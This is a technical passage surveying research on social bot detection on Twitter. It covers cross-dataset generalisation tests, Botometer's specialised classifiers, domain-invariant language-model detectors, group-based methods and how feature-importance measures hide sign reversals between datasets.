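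Researchers can also train a classifier on all the datasets except one and test it on the one left out, which is closer to how they build such tools. The left-out dataset's bots, people, topic and labelling rules are all new to the classifier, so researchers can't tell from a low score which of them caused the errors. A high score means little if the left-out dataset shares accounts with the others, as several do. Large datasets also dominate the training. The midterm-2018 dataset, for example, has 120 bots for every one in rtbust.

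In a leave-one-bot-class-out test, researchers train a classifier on people and many groups of bots, then test it on a group of bots they held back. This isolates the effect of unfamiliar bots. But every test account is a bot, so the test measures only recall, the share of bots found. A classifier that called every account a bot would score 100%, and the test doesn't measure how often a classifier would flag unfamiliar people as bots.

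### Leaving out one botnet

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) named the last design "leave one botnet out" in *LOBO*. They gathered more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 groups. The largest were accounts flagged by the automatic bot detector DeBot; the "Bursty" bots, which posted a few scam links and fell silent; and the "Star Wars" bots, which tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. For the human class, they started from one real user and collected that user's friends, then the friends of those friends, for up to four steps, assuming that real people seldom follow bots.

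One study used at most 30,000 accounts from each group of bots, about 105,000 in total, and the same number of human accounts. Its best classifier combined many small decision trees, each of which corrected errors of the earlier ones. It correctly classified 97.8% of the accounts held back from training. When it was trained without one group of bots and tested on that group, with each group left out in turn, it detected 54.9% of the bots on average.

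Large groups might have distorted this result, so they repeated the test with 500 accounts per group and 100 random draws. Accuracy in ordinary testing was 93.9%, but average recall on the group left out of training was 57.5%. They also measured how fast recall rose when they added a few accounts from that group to the training data.

| Group left out | Found with no examples | With 8 examples | With 32 | With 256 |
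|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty bots | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Fake followers from one shop | 89.9% | 89.6% | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| Fake followers from three shops | 86.7% | 86.8% | 87.6% | 90.6% |
| DeBot's bots | 86.7% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| Rome candidate's retweeters | 64.9% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 95.9% |
| Bots with about 100,000 followers | 64.2% | 67.3% | 74.2% | 95.3% |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
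| Job-offer bots, group 2 | 4.0% | 85.3% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Older spammers | 1.7% | 10.5% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Phone-app promoters | 0.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% | 98.3% |

(The paper's prose swaps the descriptions of the Rome and phone-app groups, but their names and sizes identify them. Three more groups are missing from the table because the paper labels them inconsistently.)

Echeverría and colleagues are too harsh in calling the 54.9% average almost as bad as random guessing. In the ordinary test, the classifier wrongly flagged only 344 of 31,505 people, or 1.1%. If the versions trained without one group of bots wrongly flagged people at about the same rate, finding 55% of unfamiliar bots would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The main result, which the average doesn't show, is that the classifier found nearly all of the bots in some unfamiliar groups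 and almost none in others.

Two of the high scores are probably too high. The 721 fake followers from three shops also appear in the collection split by shop, as groups of 33, 64 and 624. When the researchers left out the group of 624, most of its accounts could still be in training as part of the 721. Without the two fake-follower groups, the average in the balanced test falls from 57.5% to 52.0%.

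Eight examples out of 500 raised recall on the app promoters from about 1% to 72%, which is useful for anyone who finds a new botnet early. But the quick recovery also suggests that the classifier was learning to recognise a particular botnet rather than automation in general. Its 30 features included the account's ID number, and the Star Wars bots all have IDs from one range, so a few examples would be enough to identify them.

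Echeverría and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 accounts from each group through Botometer. It gave a score above 0.5 to 99% of the app promoters, which their own classifier had missed, and to 3% of the Bursty bots, which their classifier had found. Two detectors can both do well in ordinary testing even though each misses kinds of bots that the other detects.

### One dataset against another

In their data-selection paper, Yang and colleagues trained a random forest on each of 11 datasets, using their 20 profile features, and tested each forest on the other ten. Some collections contain only bots or only people, so they combined these into datasets with both. For instance, they split a set of verified users in two and added one half to the botwiki bots and the other to purchased fake followers.

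No forest did well on all the other datasets. Some AUCs were below 0.5, meaning the forest ranked people above bots. *Evaluation of social bot detection models* (Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk, 2022) reprints the values for seven of the datasets. The averages below are calculated from those values.

| Trained on ↓, tested on → | botwiki + verified | vendor + verified | cresci-2017 | gilani-2017 | rtbust | feedback + political | cresci-stock | Average |
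|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| botwiki + verified | – | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| vendor + verified | 1.00 | – | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.88 | – | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| rtbust | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.57 | – | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| feedback + political | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.50 | – | 0.54 | 0.77 |
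| cresci-stock | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | 0.75 |
| **Average** | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | |

The average score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.77 across training datasets, but from 0.59 to 0.97 across test datasets. A detector tested on the botwiki bots and verified users will therefore score well almost whatever it was trained on, and one tested on rtbust will score poorly. The scores of 0.99 and 1.00 are also less impressive than they look, because the human accounts in those two datasets are halves of the same set.

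Yang and colleagues call a dataset separable if random forests trained on other datasets do well on it, and generalizable if a random forest trained on it does well on other datasets. Across the 11 datasets, the Spearman rank correlation between the two properties was 0.18 (p = 0.6), so a dataset whose bots are easy to find is not necessarily a good one to train on. But with only 11 datasets, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a moderate correlation could still exist.

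There are two proposed explanations for the contradictions between datasets. One is that different people labelled the accounts by different standards. The other is that 20 features may be too few to show that two kinds of bots that look contradictory have something in common.

Hays and colleagues ran the same kind of test with even fewer features: the number of followers, accounts followed, tweets, and Twitter lists an account is on. Most of their forests did no better on another dataset than guessing or giving every account the same label. They got similar results when they used all the features each pair of datasets shared.

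### Four detectors on 20 datasets

Torusdağ and colleagues tested four published detectors. Efthimion and colleagues' detector is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best divides two classes. Kudugunta and Ferrara's combines many weak classifiers and uses ten profile features. The other two were Botometer and a method from Cresci's group that compares accounts with one another.

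The Efthimion detector reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.96 on mixtures of the datasets used in the original papers, and the Kudugunta detector reached 0.98 to 0.99. Torusdağ and colleagues then trained both detectors on those datasets and tested them on others.

| Test data | Same label for every account | Efthimion detector | Kudugunta detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities and porn bots | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
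| Purchased followers, verified users, political bots | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| cresci-stock | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| botwiki bots and Botometer feedback | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| rtbust | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The first column can be calculated from the number of bots and humans in each test set. On the feedback data, both detectors did worse than simply labelling every account a bot.

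Classifications of individual accounts were also unstable. Torusdağ and colleagues trained each detector once on cresci-2017 and once on the Botometer feedback accounts, then compared how the two versions classified the 517 feedback accounts they could use. By their breakdown, the two versions of the Efthimion detector classified 279 accounts differently, more than half, and the two versions of the Kudugunta detector classified 101 differently. The Efthimion detector's features are also very coarse. The 14,368 accounts in cresci-2017 produced only 120 different rows of numbers, so the detector can't distinguish most accounts from many others.

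The paper concludes that Botometer is the best of the four because it had the highest AUC in 30 of 42 comparisons. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the 42 scores are the ones in the matrix above, which came from forests with 20 profile features and not from Botometer. Botometer needs live accounts, so the researchers could not run it on the old datasets and copied its scores from earlier papers.

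### Leaving one dataset out

Training on more datasets should help, because it exposes the classifier to more kinds of bots. Hays and colleagues trained each forest on nine datasets, using the same four features, and tested it on the tenth.

| Dataset left out | Balanced accuracy on the training datasets | Balanced accuracy on the left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
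| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The four features make a weak detector even on familiar data, but that can't explain the fall from 0.78 to 0.52. The forests failed on gilani-2017 and rtbust mainly by missing bots. Hays and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores, combined with the dataset sizes, imply that the forests found roughly one bot in seven in gilani-2017 and one in five in rtbust.

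The two highest scores are for Cresci collections, and neither was really unseen. All 3,351 bots in cresci-2015 are also in cresci-2017, because Cresci's group reused its fake followers. A forest tested on cresci-2015 had therefore trained on all the bots in that dataset. It correctly classified well over 90% of them, but only about 70 to 75% of the human accounts.

The effect is clearest on the yang-2013 dataset, whose 1,000 bots are the "older spammers" in cresci-2017. The reported scores imply that the forest found nearly all of these bots but also misclassified about three-quarters of the human accounts as bots.

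Shared accounts explain only part of the result for cresci-2017. About 40% of its bots are also in cresci-2015 or yang-2013. The forest found about 82% of the bots, so even if it found every shared one, it must have found about 70% of the others. Hays and colleagues suggest that shared methods explain the rest of the result, because one group collected and labelled both Cresci datasets in similar ways. They offer the same explanation for midterm-2018, but the Botometer team, not Cresci's group, made that dataset.

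Detectors can also transfer poorly between parts of a single dataset. *TwiBot-20* (2021), which introduced the dataset of the same name, trained a detector on one of the dataset's four areas of interest. That detector did worse on the full test set than one trained on all four areas, though it also had fewer accounts to learn from. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided the MGTAB dataset into ten communities of connected accounts, trained detectors on one and tested them on another. Supervised detectors that use the network of connections transferred poorly. Within each dataset, the same team collected and labelled all the accounts, so differences between collection methods can't be the only reason detectors fail to transfer. Bots and people also differ from one part of a platform to another.

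### Choosing which datasets to train on

If datasets contradict one another, a classifier might do better when trained on fewer of them. Yang and colleagues tested this with the eight datasets that Botometer used for training at the time. Of the 255 possible combinations, 247 contained both bots and people, and the team trained a random forest on each of those.

They ranked the 247 forests on six tests. Four measured AUC on datasets outside the eight training datasets, one was ordinary cross-validation, and one measured agreement with Botometer on 100,000 random accounts. They multiplied each forest's six ranks and chose M196, which had the smallest product. M196 had trained on five of the eight datasets, leaving out caverlee-2011, the porn bots and the purchased followers. M246 had trained on all eight.

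| Tested on | M196 (five datasets) | M246 (all eight) | Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| botwiki + verified | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

M196 was trained on three fewer datasets than M246 but beat it on every test, which is good evidence that adding labelled accounts can make a detector worse. The usual theory that more data helps assumes that the labels are right and all the accounts come from the same population, and neither assumption holds here.

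However, the improvement was largest where detection was already easy. On rtbust, M196's AUC was 0.60, not far above chance and below Botometer's 0.71. A forest trained on rtbust itself reached 0.87 in cross-validation, so the features are useful on that dataset, but what M196 learned from the other datasets did not carry over well.

The scores on the four outside datasets are also somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues used those datasets to choose M196 from 247 forests, and the best of that many will score well partly by luck. A clean test would need a dataset that was not used to choose the model. Yang and colleagues also report that no forest beat Botometer on all four datasets.

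### A separate classifier for each kind of bot

The Botometer team's next remedy was the tool's fourth version, which used specialised forests. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) found that when they tested a forest on an unfamiliar dataset, people still got low bot scores, but so did many bots. They concluded that people are fairly alike across datasets while bots vary. In cresci-2017, for example, the most useful feature for spotting traditional spambots was how much their use of adjectives varied, while for fake followers it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers.

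They therefore kept one general forest to recognise people and trained a separate forest for each type of bot, on all the bots of that type and an equal number of people. If $s_0$ is the general forest's bot score and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the specialists' scores, the system compares

$$1-s_0,\; s_1,\; s_2,\; \dots,\; s_n$$

and the largest value wins. Suppose the general forest gives an account 0.30, so its case for "human" is 0.70, and the fake-follower forest gives it 0.90. The fake-follower forest wins and the account gets a high bot score. If the general forest had given it 0.05, its case for "human" would have been 0.95 and it would have won.

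On average across six test datasets, recall rose from 42% to 84%, precision from 52% to 64%, and F1 from 47% to 73%. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues point out that the six datasets are not independent. Two contain botwiki bots that were also in the training data, and one has only 27 bots. One dataset takes its bots from one of the others and its people from another.

The gain was much smaller when they merged the test data and removed duplicates. Recall rose from 77% to 86%, precision stayed at 70% and F1 rose from 73% to 77%. The merged set has 9,432 bots and 8,862 people, so these figures imply that the new version wrongly flagged about 39% of the people as bots, up from about 35%. Balanced accuracy rose from about 0.71 to 0.73. Much of the gain in F1 came from flagging more accounts, both bots and people.

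With this design, the team can handle a new type of bot by training one more forest and leaving the others unchanged. In a trial on the varol-icwsm accounts, this needed fewer labelled examples than retraining a single large forest, in which the older and larger groups of bots outweigh the new one.

Specialisation assumes that datasets grouped under one type are samples of the same population. Hays and colleagues tested this by training small decision trees to identify which dataset an account came from.

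| Accounts | Datasets | Balanced accuracy of the tree | Balanced accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers | 7 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Fake followers | 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Other bots | 3 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Humans | 6 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

A decision tree could recognise many of the spam accounts by simple signs. For instance, most of the porn bots had liked several tweets, while other spammers had not. A single condition separated the two sets of fake followers. Hays and colleagues conclude that each dataset covers a narrow range of accounts of its type, and that collecting many more datasets in the same way would not help much.

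The trees don't quite prove that, because spammers from seven sources might differ from one another and still all differ from people in the same way. The botnet tests are better evidence because they left out one group of spammers while keeping other groups in the training data. Recall was 4% on the job-offer bots and under 2% on the older spammers. A forest trained on the remaining groups to detect spammers in general would probably have missed most of the omitted accounts too.

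The results for people partly support Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues. The tree was much worse at telling human datasets apart than spammer datasets, so people seem more alike than spammers, but it could still distinguish the human datasets to some extent.

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues warn in their conclusion that cross-dataset results depend heavily on which datasets a team picks, and that it is easy to pick examples that make any method look bad. A team could just as easily pick examples that make a method look good.

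### Hiding the source dataset from the classifier

A newer approach trains the classifier to ignore where an account came from. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* describes one such method, MGDIL. Its team first turned each profile into a short text and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, summarise the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose. They then fine-tuned a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on three goals at once:

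$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{con}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of whether an account is a bot. The second trains a small extra network to predict which dataset each account came from, and trains the main model to make that prediction harder. The third pulls together the model's representations of bots from different datasets, does the same for people, and pushes the two groups apart. The two $\lambda$ values weight the second and third terms.

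The team trained MGDIL on 13 datasets and tested it on two newer ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023, whose bots use language models to write their posts. The table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans.

| Method | TwiBot-20 | Fox-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MGDIL | 79.8% (76.7) | 96.4% (94.1) |
| MGDIL without the second and third goals | 77.1% (74.4) | 93.7% (89.4) |
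| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text | 77.4% (73.0) | (70.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with a prompt and no training | 57.4% (38.5) | 80.0% (56.9) |

A random forest trained on profile data had a macro-F1 of 60 on TwiBot-20 and 23 on Fox-2023. These are good results for MGDIL by the standards of cross-dataset tests, and they varied little between repeated runs.

However, removing the second and third goals, which are meant to hide the dataset, lowered accuracy by only about 2.7 points on each dataset. Most of the advantage over the forest came from the text summaries and the fine-tuned language model. Two experiments each tested a version without those goals. These versions should be nearly the same model, but their macro-F1 on Fox-2023 is 89 in one experiment and 70 in the other. Ordinary fine-tuning gave widely different results between runs, so the goals may matter more for stability than for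 average accuracy.

Training a model to ignore which dataset an account came from removes only the shortcuts that differ between datasets. Nothing in the training discourages a shortcut that many datasets share. Two of the 13 training datasets consist entirely of celebrities or verified users, all labelled human, and a single rule based on the verified badge classifies 82% of TwiBot-20 correctly. If MGDIL's input includes the badge, it could have learned that rule and done well on TwiBot-20 without learning much about automation. Six of the 13 datasets also contain only bots or only people, so the dataset determines the label. Training the model to forget the dataset therefore also pushes it to forget some of what distinguishes bots from people.

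### Whether anyone could collect a representative sample

Each of these remedies still relies on collections that may not represent the bots on a platform. In their handbook chapter, Yang and colleagues attribute poor generalisation largely to the scarcity of representative datasets. They write that adding enough varied accounts to keep up with new bots is overwhelmingly expensive, because people usually have to label the accounts.

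Cresci and colleagues argue that nobody can draw a random sample of bots whose operators are hiding. If they are right, a dataset can cover only the bots that someone has already caught.

Even if researchers cannot draw a random sample of bots, they could draw a random sample of accounts without knowing anything about botnets. Labellers would then have to recognise the hidden bots in the sample, and crowdworkers in the cresci-2017 experiment found only 24% of the social spambots. A random sample would also split up the botnets, so labellers could not spot a bot by comparing it with others from the same botnet. On a platform with 300 million accounts, a sample of 100,000 would contain on average a third of one account from a botnet of 1,000.

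Cresci and colleagues also object to how critics interpret the cross-dataset tests. A detector built to find synchronised retweeting will fail on accounts that only follow people, which they regard as misuse of the detector rather than a flaw in it. They say a fair evaluation should use the definition of a bot that the detector was built on, but admit that this conflicts with the need to test on unfamiliar bots. Their objection applies to specialised detectors, but much less to Botometer or M196, whose makers intended them for general use and tested them across datasets themselves.

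The criticism that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors also applies to most of the other cross-dataset tests. The random forests and decision trees in these tests classify each account from its own features alone, so the results may not apply to methods that compare accounts.

### Comparing accounts with one another

Group-based detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike. A researcher chooses a measure of similarity, such as the timing of retweets, and groups the accounts that score high on it. The method doesn't need earlier data from a botnet to detect it, so it could catch a new one on its first campaign if its accounts are similar enough.

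The version that Torusdağ and colleagues tested represents each account's actions as a string of letters, as Cresci's group did with the stock accounts. A stands for an ordinary tweet, C for a retweet and T for a reply. The method then looks for long strings that many accounts share. The researcher sets a cutoff where the length of the shared string drops sharply, and classes the accounts above it as bots.

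Torusdağ and colleagues confirmed the published F1 of 0.95 on the combination of Rome bots, Amazon bots and genuine accounts that Cresci's group had used. The F1 fell to 0.31 when they added the phone-app promoters, and it was 0.45 on a wider mixture with fake followers and older spammers. They conclude that the method's basic assumption, that bots behave alike, does not hold.

Another explanation, at least as likely, is that the app promoters tweeted too little to share very long strings. They averaged 124 tweets each, compared with more than 1,600 for the Rome bots. Mixing several botnets in one pool also makes it harder to separate bots from genuine accounts with a single threshold, because each botnet has its own degree of similarity and its members may resemble one another without resembling bots in general.

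On the first combination, the method of Torusdağ and colleagues had an F1 of 0.95 on all the accounts but 0.18 on a random fifth of them set aside for testing. The two scores should be about the same, so one of the calculations is probably wrong. They also tried several positions for the line and kept the one with the highest score, which requires labels. A researcher looking for unknown bots would have to place the line without labels.

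Group-based detectors have some limits that a better dataset would not remove. They detect coordination, which people can also do by hand, and they miss bots that work alone, such as the art bots on botwiki.org. They are also slow because they compare pairs of accounts, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts, so 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs. For this reason, Yang and colleagues gave up on detecting coordination and built a classifier that can check every public tweet as it appears.

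The detector in *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* first learns patterns in the network of accounts without labels, then trains on labelled examples. It and similar methods transferred better between the ten communities of the MGTAB dataset than purely supervised methods did.

Researchers can also use a group-based detector to produce labels for a supervised one, as Yang and colleagues suggest in their handbook chapter. Cresci and colleagues labelled the bots in the cresci-stock dataset this way, by their similar timelines. But forests trained on profile features from other datasets averaged an AUC of only 0.59 on cresci-stock, the lowest of the seven datasets in the matrix. These forests examine each profile separately, so they cannot detect an account that is suspicious only because it resembles others.

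## Feature importance without feature direction

In some cross-dataset tests, the AUC fell below 0.5, which is roughly what a forest would score if its features were useless on the new accounts. A score well below 0.5 usually means that some feature that indicated "bot" in the training data indicates "human" in the test data. Researchers can easily miss this reversal because they tend to report how much a classifier relies on each feature, but not whether the feature pushes it towards "bot" or "human".

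### Three measures of importance

Impurity importance is calculated while a forest is trained. Each split in a tree lowers the Gini impurity. For each feature, the software adds up these reductions, weighted by the share of accounts that reach each split, and averages the totals over the trees. The result is never negative and doesn't show whether a high value of the feature makes an account more likely to be classified as a bot or as a human.

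Permutation importance is the drop in a trained classifier's accuracy after shuffling one column of the test data, so that each account receives, for example, another account's follower count. A large drop means that the classifier relied on that column. A negative value means that the classifier did better with the shuffled column, not that the feature is a sign of being human.

This measure can also mislead when two features carry the same information. If a forest can use either an account's follower count or its followers gained per day, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so both may look unimportant. Matyjaszek (2026), in *Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level*, chose SHAP values partly because they handle such overlaps better.

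SHAP values do carry a sign. Each one belongs to a single feature of a single account. As Shevtsov and colleagues explain in their study of the 2020 US election, the method comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributed. Here the players are the features and the payout is the account's score:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

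$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out feature $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average score the classifier gives when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in score when feature $j$ is added, and the fraction weights that change so that the sum is its average over every order in which the features could be added. An account's SHAP values add up to its score minus the average score. If the score is a bot score, a positive value means the feature raises the account's score towards "bot".

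Researchers usually show SHAP values in a summary plot, with one dot per account for each feature, red where the feature's value is high and blue where it is low. If the red dots lie on the positive side, high values of that feature push the prediction towards "bot". The plot ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value, so a paper that prints only that ranking omits the direction.

### Equal importance, opposite rules

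Suppose two datasets each contain 100 bots and 100 humans. In dataset A, 90 bots and 10 humans tweet heavily, perhaps because the bots are spammers. In dataset B, 10 bots and 90 humans tweet heavily, perhaps because the bots are purchased followers that hardly post and the humans are political enthusiasts.

The Gini impurity before any split is 0.5 in both datasets. Splitting on heavy tweeting leaves an impurity of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ on each side, so the reduction is 0.32 in both. But a tree trained on A classifies heavy tweeters as bots, while a tree trained on B classifies them as human.

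| Measure, for a tree trained and tested on the same dataset | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity reduction | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Permutation importance (fall in accuracy) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average size of the SHAP values | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| SHAP value of a heavy tweeter | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| SHAP value of a light tweeter | −0.40 | +0.40 |

The rule learned on A classifies 180 of the 200 accounts in A correctly but only 20 of the 200 in B, so its accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A reader could have predicted this drop only from the last two rows of the table.

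Permutation importance can also reveal the reversal if someone trains the tree on A and shuffles the column in B. Accuracy rises from 0.1 to about 0.5, so the importance is about −0.4. But this requires B's labels, and anyone who has them can already measure the tree's accuracy of 0.1 on B.

Pooling the datasets hides the feature's importance instead. Among the 400 accounts, 100 of the 200 bots and 100 of the 200 humans tweet heavily, so a split on heavy tweeting does not reduce impurity. A researcher who selected features by importance would discard the feature, although it separates bots from humans very well within each dataset.

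Heavy tweeting becomes useful again if another feature reveals which dataset an account came from. Suppose everyone in A tweets in Italian and everyone in B in English. A two-level tree can then flag heavy tweeters in Italian and light tweeters in English, which classifies 90% of the pooled accounts correctly. If the tree splits on language first, all of the 0.32 goes to heavy tweeting and language gets an importance of zero. If it splits on heavy tweeting first, language gets all of the 0.32 instead. Both trees make the same predictions, and the choice between them is nearly arbitrary because neither split helps on its own.

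Such a tree would score very well in cross-validation on the pooled data, but it would classify nearly all English-language spammers from a third source as people.

### Accounts that follow many others

The effect of "friends", Twitter's term for the accounts that a user follows, seems to differ in direction between real datasets. In a SHAP plot for M196, a forest that Yang and colleagues trained on five datasets, having many friends or adding them quickly pushed an account towards "bot". Many followers, many likes given and a high ratio of followers to friends pushed it towards "human". Yang and colleagues took this as support for the intuition that bots eagerly follow others but attract fewer followers.

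*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) describes 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. The bots have far fewer friends (accounts they follow) than the humans. The average logarithm of the number of friends is 2.93 for bots and 6.01 for humans, or about 18 friends and about 400. The paper also ranks features by impurity importance, and the number of friends comes second, behind account age. Someone who knew M196's plot and saw only this ranking would probably assume that having many friends was evidence of a bot here too.

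The two findings are not strictly comparable, though. The SHAP plot shows a feature's effect in a model that also uses 19 other features, while Katyal's averages show raw differences between two groups. Both findings can be true of the same accounts, as these invented figures show.

| Accounts | Bots with more than 200 friends | Humans with more than 200 friends |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 40 of 80 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
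| Old accounts | 18 of 20 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| All accounts | 58 of 100 (58%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

Bots are less likely than humans to have many friends overall, because most bots are new and new accounts have had little time to find friends. But among accounts of the same age, bots are more likely to have many friends. A classifier given each account's age would treat having many friends as a sign of a bot, even though the overall percentages associate it with humans.

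Katyal's bot accounts are on average about 1,000 days younger than the human accounts, so something like this could be happening. A SHAP plot for Katyal's own forest would show whether it is, and the data and code are public.

The human class is also unusual. Twitter had verified 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots, and the humans had gained an average of 741 followers a day. The gap between 18 friends and 400 may therefore reflect how bots differ from well-known people more than how they differ from ordinary users. The two sources do agree on the ratio of friends to followers, which averages 14.6 for Katyal's bots and 1.5 for the humans.

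Other studies also disagree about the ratio. In 2015, Cresci and colleagues reviewed a blogger's list of bot signs, which included having about 100 friends for every follower. *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018) reports that most bots by then had about as many followers as friends. Twitter limited accounts to 5,000 friends unless their ratio met an undisclosed condition, and bots got past the limit by following one another. The study therefore used a ratio close to one, in accounts with more than 100 followers, as a sign of a bot.

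In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), bots had more followers per friend than humans. Among the most popular accounts, the ratio was 629,011 to 1 for bots and 144,612 to 1 for humans. An automated news feed with millions of readers has little need to follow other accounts, whereas purchased followers are created to follow them. Depending on which of these studies supplied its training data, a classifier could learn to associate bots with a low, balanced or high ratio of followers to friends.

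### Retweet bots that were neither new nor hyperactive

Account age and heavy activity are two of the most common signs used to detect bots. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021), in *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, checked these signs against accounts known to have sold retweets. In an earlier study, Golbeck had opened an account with no followers, posted 18 deliberately dull tweets and bought 100 retweets for each. More than three years later, 862 of the accounts that had retweeted them were still on Twitter. Elmas and colleagues added 5,332 suspended accounts that had retweeted the same sellers' other customers, and compared the bots with 27,622 accounts labelled human in earlier datasets, including several Cresci collections.

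Most of the suspended bots were opened in 2013 but became active only in April 2015. Most of the surviving ones were opened between 2009 and 2013 but started retweeting in bulk only in March 2017. Elmas and colleagues think the survivors were ordinary accounts that someone had hijacked, and 33 owners tweeted that this had happened to them. A hijacked account's age is the time since its owner joined Twitter, so it gives no information about the software.

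Whether the bots were more active than the humans depends on the measure.

| Measure | Humans | Retweet bots |
|---|---|---|
| Total posts | 24,560 | 6,153 |
| Share that posted at least 50 times on their busiest day | 42% | 16% |
| Posts per day | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Share of posts that were retweets | 34.5% | 91.3% |
| Share of retweets made within a minute of the original | 4% | 1.25% |
| Average delay before a retweet, in minutes | 313 | 246 |

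(The study's own summary table swaps the two figures for total posts, but its text and chart have them the right way round.)

The bots posted slightly more per day, but the humans had posted more in total and were more likely to have had a very busy day. The bots also retweeted faster on average, but the humans made more of the very quick retweets that *RTbust* had treated as suspicious. Contrary to the usual assumption, 57% of the suspended bots had more followers than friends, though only 24% of the surviving bots did.

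Part of this contrast comes from the choice of human accounts. They came from datasets about elections, stocks and prolific retweeters, where people tweet a lot, so a bot with a modest posting limit seems inactive by comparison. Of the humans who mostly retweeted, 43% came from cresci-stock-2018 alone. The bots came from a few sellers, and other sellers may run theirs differently.

That stock dataset contains 797 of the 862 surviving retweeters, with 664 labelled as bots and 133 as humans. A classifier trained on it would learn from accounts that behave similarly but have different labels.

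The share of retweets is the only feature in the table that separates the groups cleanly. Elmas and colleagues say a simple rule based on it would catch bots like these but also misclassify as bots thousands of real people who use Twitter to amplify their favourite accounts.

### When bots copy human values

A feature can also stop working without reversing. Katyal tested this by simulating an operator who uses a language model to make bots' posts look human. The detector was a forest that used 12 features of an account's biography and one sampled tweet, such as their length and number of links. Its AUC on unaltered accounts was 0.842.

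The milder attack used rules to edit the bots' tweets, cutting links, hashtags and mentions to human levels and removing runs of capital letters. This lowered the AUC to 0.785. The stronger attack replaced the bots' feature values with values drawn from the humans in the training data.

| Share of the attack applied | AUC, text features | AUC, account-history features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 | 0.981 |
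| 25% | 0.784 | 0.981 |
| 50% | 0.681 | 0.981 |
| 75% | 0.618 | 0.981 |
| 100% | 0.466 | 0.981 |

The AUC of 0.466 is consistent with chance, though Katyal describes it as well below chance. Once bots have human feature values, the features contain no information about the label, so the expected AUC is 0.5. The test set had 314 bots and 416 humans, so the standard error around 0.5 is about 0.02, and a gap of at least 0.034 would occur by chance about one time in nine.

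The dip may also have a more systematic cause. The copied values came from accounts labelled human in the forest's training data. Because a forest partly memorises its training accounts, it may have scored the disguised bots as slightly more human than real people it had never seen. In the invented datasets above, by contrast, the link between heavy tweeting and being a bot truly reverses, and the AUC would fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

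The account-history column is flat because the attack changed only text features. Katyal concludes that detectors should rely mainly on account history, which is expensive to fake. That advice calls for caution because the sellers of the purchased retweeters had old accounts to offer, and Katyal acknowledges that operators can buy aged accounts.

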